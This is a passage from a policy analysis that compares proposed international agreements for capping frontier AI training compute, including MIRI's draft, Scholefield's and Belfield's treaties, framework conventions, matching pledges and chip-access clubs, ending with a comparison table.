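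If duties apply only above a common threshold, no one has to decide which states count as developing, and a country with no large training runs has nothing to report. Belfield expects rules of this kind to concern only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and argues that complying would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. ICT4Peace proposes a similar treaty, with a small set of binding rules for the most dangerous systems, voluntary technical cooperation below that level, and full national discretion over everything else.

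ICT4Peace's threshold combines compute and capability, and the drafters would have to decide whether a model must meet both criteria or only one. If both were required, a state with very efficient developers could avoid the threshold by staying below the compute figure. Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have fallen below a compute threshold of 10²⁶ despite scoring nearly as well as Grok 4. Requiring only one would cover such models but would also mean more testing for smaller developers.

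Automatic graduation suits a treaty whose members insist on two classes. Graduation would follow from a measurement and would not need the state's consent, unlike a change of list under the climate convention. If State B graduates when its largest run reaches 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the leaders have another 9 to 21 months before State B reaches their cap. But the treaty cannot lighten reporting duties, because a state that reports less is harder to measure, and the other parties would then know least about the states that were about to catch up.

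Shared access comes closest to what most developing countries say they want. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests a global hub, modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, to build AI skills, transfer technology and coordinate help. ICT4Peace proposes helping countries adapt open models and pool computing power by region.

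Some ways of including developing countries would be mostly ceremonial. Cai and Guan, in *The Differentiated Global South*, argue that inclusion depends on capability rather than "seats at the table". By their standard, a developing country is included only if it can evaluate models, regulate what it buys, build datasets and get computing power. If more of these countries could evaluate models, a training treaty would also benefit, because it would have more competent testers from outside the frontier states.

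Access would do less for China, which already has strong models of its own and wants chips. It also wouldn't satisfy a government that wants military AI no rival can switch off. The leaders could never take back the weights of a powerful model once they shared them, so they would do better to offer supervised use of the most capable systems and share weights only for weaker ones.

The best combination is probably a common threshold and an equal cap, with access for states that have little capacity. A close follower such as China would have no exemption from the cap, though it could ask that the cap not start below the leaders' existing models. The same limits would apply to any large run in the Gulf states or Japan. A state without a testing institute could have a year to set one up. During that year, testers from another party would examine its large runs, and no run above the threshold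 could start until they had access.

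## Combining pledges with binding limits and incentives

States could set a common threshold and an equal cap through pledges they are free to drop or through binding duties. Several researchers have drafted binding treaties on AI training, all stricter than anything governments now seem likely to pledge. States could also combine pledges with binding rules, or reward those that accept stricter limits.

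### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would stop the training of more capable general AI models until developers know how to make them safe, which might take decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over its code, data and compute estimate, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run on site. A technical body could later pause the run if a checkpoint looked alarming. In an emergency, the body's director could change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days.

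These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model of that size.

States would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster too small for monitoring could not easily break the ban. Finding all the larger clusters would be hard, since even a site with 1,000 chips is barely recognisable in satellite images. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which would otherwise let small clusters train dangerous models.

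The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides unanimously. A state accused of a violation would have five days to respond. The council could then order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members could also restrict trade and visas and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility that was developing superintelligence. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

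Such measures might work against a small state, but they look much weaker against the two founders, the United States and China. If the unanimity rule covers findings of violation, each could veto a finding against itself, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. A founder that withdrew also seems unlikely to help its rival dismantle its own AI industry. The main deterrent between them would be the same as under pledge-and-review, that each can resume training if the other does.

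Other drafts spread power more widely. The one on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a council of 15 states that decides most matters by majority, so other members could outvote the United States and China together. MIRI's two-member council removes that risk by excluding all other countries. A French laboratory would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors for a fairly modest training run. An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), calls for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

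### Two less drastic treaties

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt a training run only if the model seemed too dangerous. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and safety culture. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Several other proposals would allow an international laboratory to train larger models, but this treaty has no such exemption.

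An institute may have deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. China, for example, would have to accept an American institute's finding that an American model was safe. The duty to pause is binding, but the state that would lose most from a pause would have a lot of influence over whether one happens.

Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set standards for frontier training, monitor companies and data centres, and help other countries benefit from AI, but it would not try to stop frontier development. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, chip-producing states would support the agency by selling large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met its standards. A country that fell short could buy again once it complied.

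Belfield thinks these institutions might take years or decades to build. The IAEA began work in 1957 but did not settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. He also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. An allied agency could stop its members from undercutting each other's rules, but it would leave out China, whose restraint they most want.

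### Reasons for binding rules, and objections

All three proposals start from the problem that a single state achieves little by holding back. MIRI estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI also expects voluntary monitoring of chips to fail, because each side would assume the other was hiding some. Scholefield and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries already face compulsory audits, and Belfield worries about "compute havens" whose lax rules attract developers.

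These are good arguments for including every frontier state and checking what each one does. They support legal force less directly, since a legal duty doesn't help inspectors find a hidden data centre. Legal force mainly makes a commitment harder to drop, because a new government must wait out a notice period and repeal the laws that implement the treaty. According to a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues cite, treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms.

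The most obvious objection is that governments won't sign. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and President Trump opposes international control of AI. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whom Scholefield and colleagues also cite, expect only declarations and non-binding agreements in the short term. MIRI concedes that the political will is missing but notes that it can appear suddenly, such as after a near miss.

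MIRI also openly acknowledges its agreement's drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo some useful AI, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments would have to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the restricted research, and an authoritarian government could abuse that tracking. MIRI replies that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because it might put unrivalled power in the hands of ten people or fewer. This argument is fair if the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but less persuasive if the alternative is a lighter treaty that also prevents such a concentration of power.

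Even MIRI's route to a halt begins with voluntary steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking their own chips. They would then exchange information and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against small first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. But no government seems ready to start with a large one, so the practical question is how to connect early pledges to later limits.

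### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention sets goals, general duties and institutions, and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. An AI convention could begin with pledge-and-review and add binding caps by protocol. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, cautiously favour a framework convention for AI. Governments could join before agreeing on the details, and a single treaty might prevent the United States and China from each building its own bloc. A detailed treaty is also very hard to amend once it is in force, which is a drawback when the technology changes quickly.

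Framework conventions have a mixed record of leading quickly to further agreements. The Montreal Protocol took effect four months after its parent convention on the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The first two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years.

Slow ratification, as well as deadlocked negotiations, caused these delays. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol five and a half years after the climate convention, but it took another seven years to enter into force. It required ratification by industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the others couldn't reach that share without Russia. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, took effect less than a year after its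 adoption.

The ozone negotiations went quickly because scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after governments signed the convention, few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were on the way. These reasons had little to do with the form of the treaty. A 1979 convention on air pollution in Europe and North America set no targets at first and took longer to strengthen. A 1985 protocol required a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions, which Britain and the United States refused to accept. Britain signed a second protocol in 1994, which gave each country its own sulphur target.

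Protocols tend to stall when the convention has postponed a disagreement. The lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, regards the need for a framework convention as a sign of deadlock, and the same deadlock returns when negotiators try to write firm duties. Some governments also treat the convention's vague duties as all they have to do.

Like ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI has few major producers, but large training runs have no cheap substitute, and governments disagree about the danger. Governments also have less time to agree on binding limits. They took two and a half years to get from the ozone convention to the Montreal Protocol. If training efficiency tripled each year, the computation needed to train a model of a given capability would fall to about one-sixteenth over the same period.

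Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid, with firm duties where states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. The convention would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and include at least basic verification from the start. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste is such a hybrid, with detailed rules on shipments but none on liability. Governments adopted a liability protocol ten years later, but it has not taken effect because too few have ratified it.

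A deadline only obliges states to negotiate, and that obligation has not been enough to bring about nuclear disarmament. The convention could make each state's latest voluntary cap binding if the parties miss the deadline. States would then have a reason to keep negotiating, but also a reason to pledge a high cap.

A framework convention can also make it easier for the United States to join later agreements. The Senate approved the climate convention in 1992, which helped President Obama join the Paris Agreement in 2016 without another Senate vote. The Senate might approve an AI convention that only required reports, even if it would reject a cap on training.

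### A binding floor under voluntary pledges

Most binding duties under the Paris Agreement are procedural. An AI treaty could require every member to give notice of large training runs, report serious incidents, and prevent a few kinds of run. Any further commitments would be voluntary pledges.

Rival states have accepted binding duties to notify each other before. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would continue to send these notices. The duty to notify outlasted the limits on weapons, perhaps because both sides feared mistaking a test for an attack.

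Governments can also agree on incident reporting quickly after a disaster. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they adopted a convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Scholefield and colleagues want AI incident reporting early because people may support strict rules only once they see evidence of harm, which reports would supply. The new channel between the United States and China could carry such reports if the two governments defined which incidents they must report.

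Deciding which runs to prohibit is the difficult part. States could ban unannounced runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and any large run at an undeclared site. They could also ban runs more than ten times larger than the largest so far. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, that last ban would affect nobody for about 20 months, so governments could sign it without cancelling any planned runs. But if training efficiency tripled each year, a run at the limit would by then be equivalent to one with about 60 times the compute of today's largest. The ban should therefore become stricter each year, though developers would probably start lobbying against it as soon as it threatened their plans.

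Villalobos and Maas suggest other red lines, including a ban on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Developers already compete to sell models that can carry out long tasks, so governments would have to define that ban much more narrowly.

The binding minimum requirements should stay in force when voluntary pledges fail. If State B exceeds its voluntary cap, State A may want to lift its own, but both would be worse off if they also stopped reporting their training runs.

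### Matching pledges

A government may be willing to accept a cap but unwilling to go first. It could file a matching pledge, which takes effect only when named rivals make the same one. For example, State A could offer a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and two inspections a year, on condition that State B does the same. State A would be bound only once State B filed identical terms. Both caps would then begin on the same day, and either state could lift its cap if the other did.

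State A's specimen pledge contains a similar condition, but the cap takes effect on a fixed date whether or not State A's rival is ready. A matching pledge gives a government the same protection that players had in Lippert and Tremewan's experiment, where they could see a partner's offer before committing themselves.

The treaty needs a rule for when the two states offer different caps. It could apply the looser cap to both, like the uniform minimum in the Munich experiment. If State A offered 10²⁶ and State B offered 3 × 10²⁶, both would be capped at 3 × 10²⁶. Asking only for "comparable" efforts would be riskier, and the European Union tried that with emissions without success.

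A matching pledge should name as few states as possible. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so it is still not in force 30 years later. An AI pledge would need to name only two or three states at first. If another country later approached the frontier, the original states could ask it to adopt the same caps, and could lift their own if it refused.

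Matching does not stop a follower from catching up or a rival from cheating in secret. If any suspected breach cancelled both caps, one false alarm could end the agreement. A more proportionate rule would give State B a short time to explain, then let State A raise its cap only by as much as State B had exceeded its own.

### Climate clubs

Matching gives rivals who prefer to keep racing no reason to want a cap. Some economists would therefore have membership include a club good, a benefit that members share and can withhold from outsiders.

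William Nordhaus described the best-known version in a 2015 article on climate change. He proposed a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no group that made more than minimal emissions cuts was stable, because each member did better by leaving and letting the others pay. With a tariff of a few per cent, most regions joined at the lower carbon prices. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff failed to hold a large club together, because joining cost more than the tariff.

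In Nordhaus's climate club model, the threat of a tariff on non-members is credible because the tariff can benefit the countries that impose it. In practice, non-members might retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to stop them. The G7 launched a climate club in 2022 but left out the tariff, which in the model is what motivates countries to join.

In Harstad's model, the main benefit of club goods may instead be that they let members choose a more ambitious bargaining procedure without too many members leaving. In the earlier example of four states with deep pledges, a member gained 1.5 by leaving. If it also lost a club good worth 2, it would stay, and all four could keep their deep pledges. This matters for AI because deep commitments from a few states are more important to a treaty than a large membership.

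The AI proposal closest to Nordhaus's club comes from Robert Trager and colleagues. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an international body would certify that a country met common standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would put pressure on countries that want to sell AI to America or Europe to meet the standards, but it would do little to change American behaviour unless most other large markets took part.

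### Chips, models and safety research as club goods

Advanced chips are the most valuable thing a club could withhold. Belfield notes that many steps in their production depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Together, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could decide who gets the best chips.

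For China, the offer would have to be relief from existing restrictions. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Belfield argues that a path to regaining access is better for China than none. But China would need to believe that complying would earn it access. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and that summer it agreed to allow them in return for a share of the revenue. If the United States trades chip access for money, or withdraws it during a tariff dispute, it cannot easily use that access to reward restraint in training.

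Belfield expects the threat of losing access to new chips to remain effective because chips soon become outdated. That is true in a race but much less so under a cap, because a state with 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days and doesn't need newer chips to do it again. A member could therefore collect chips for several years, leave, and exceed the cap. Monitoring the chips it had received would reduce this risk. Refusing to sell chips to outsiders also encourages smuggling and gives them a reason to build their own chip industry, as Belfield acknowledges.

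Access to the best models is easier to withdraw, because a company can cut off a customer within minutes. This access would appeal more to countries without frontier developers than to China. Safety research is a poor club good because withholding it would hurt members. If a laboratory finds a better way to keep models under control, its own country is safer when rivals use the method too.

Access to chips and leading models wouldn't give the United States much reason to join, as it already has both. China might offer a steady supply of rare earths, which are metals used in many high-tech products and which it restricted from export in 2025. Exchanging chips for rare earths could help both sides accept a cap on training, but any trade dispute could then cause the safety agreement to collapse as well.

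Chip access would probably do more to attract the Gulf states and India, which want computing power and depend on foreign suppliers. But Belfield warns that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent the conditions on access, much as many states resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

### The designs compared

Entries in italics are judgements. The others describe a draft's terms, its writers' expectations or past treaties.

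| Design | Depth | Likely members | Verification needed | Speed of adoption | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge-and-review alone | *Shallow* | *Most states, perhaps including the US and China* | *Little while pledges are shallow* | Under a year from adoption to force for Paris | Questions and publicity |
| MIRI's draft | No runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | *None at present* | Monitoring of all clusters above 16 H100s | *Many years, unless a disaster changes minds* | Sanctions, with force as a last resort |
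| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | A pause for models that institutes judge too dangerous | *Some US allies, but not the US or China at first* | Tests during training and checks on chips | *Several years* | Governments must halt the run |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Common standards but no halt | US allies, probably without China | Chip registry and data centre audits | Years or decades | Loss of access to new chips |
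| Framework convention, then protocols | *Shallow until a protocol succeeds* | *Most states at first, fewer for each protocol* | *Little before the first protocol* | 4 months to 11 years between convention and first protocol in the cases above | *Criticism until a protocol adds more* |
| Binding floor with pledges above it | *Shallow at first, deeper as runs approach the ban* | *Possibly the US and China* | *Satellite and power data, then inspections* | *One to three years* | *A public finding, and rivals may lift voluntary caps* |
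| Matching pledges | *As deep as the least willing rival accepts* | *Two or three frontier states* | *Meters and inspectors at large sites* | *Months once rivals agree on terms* | Rivals may lift their caps |
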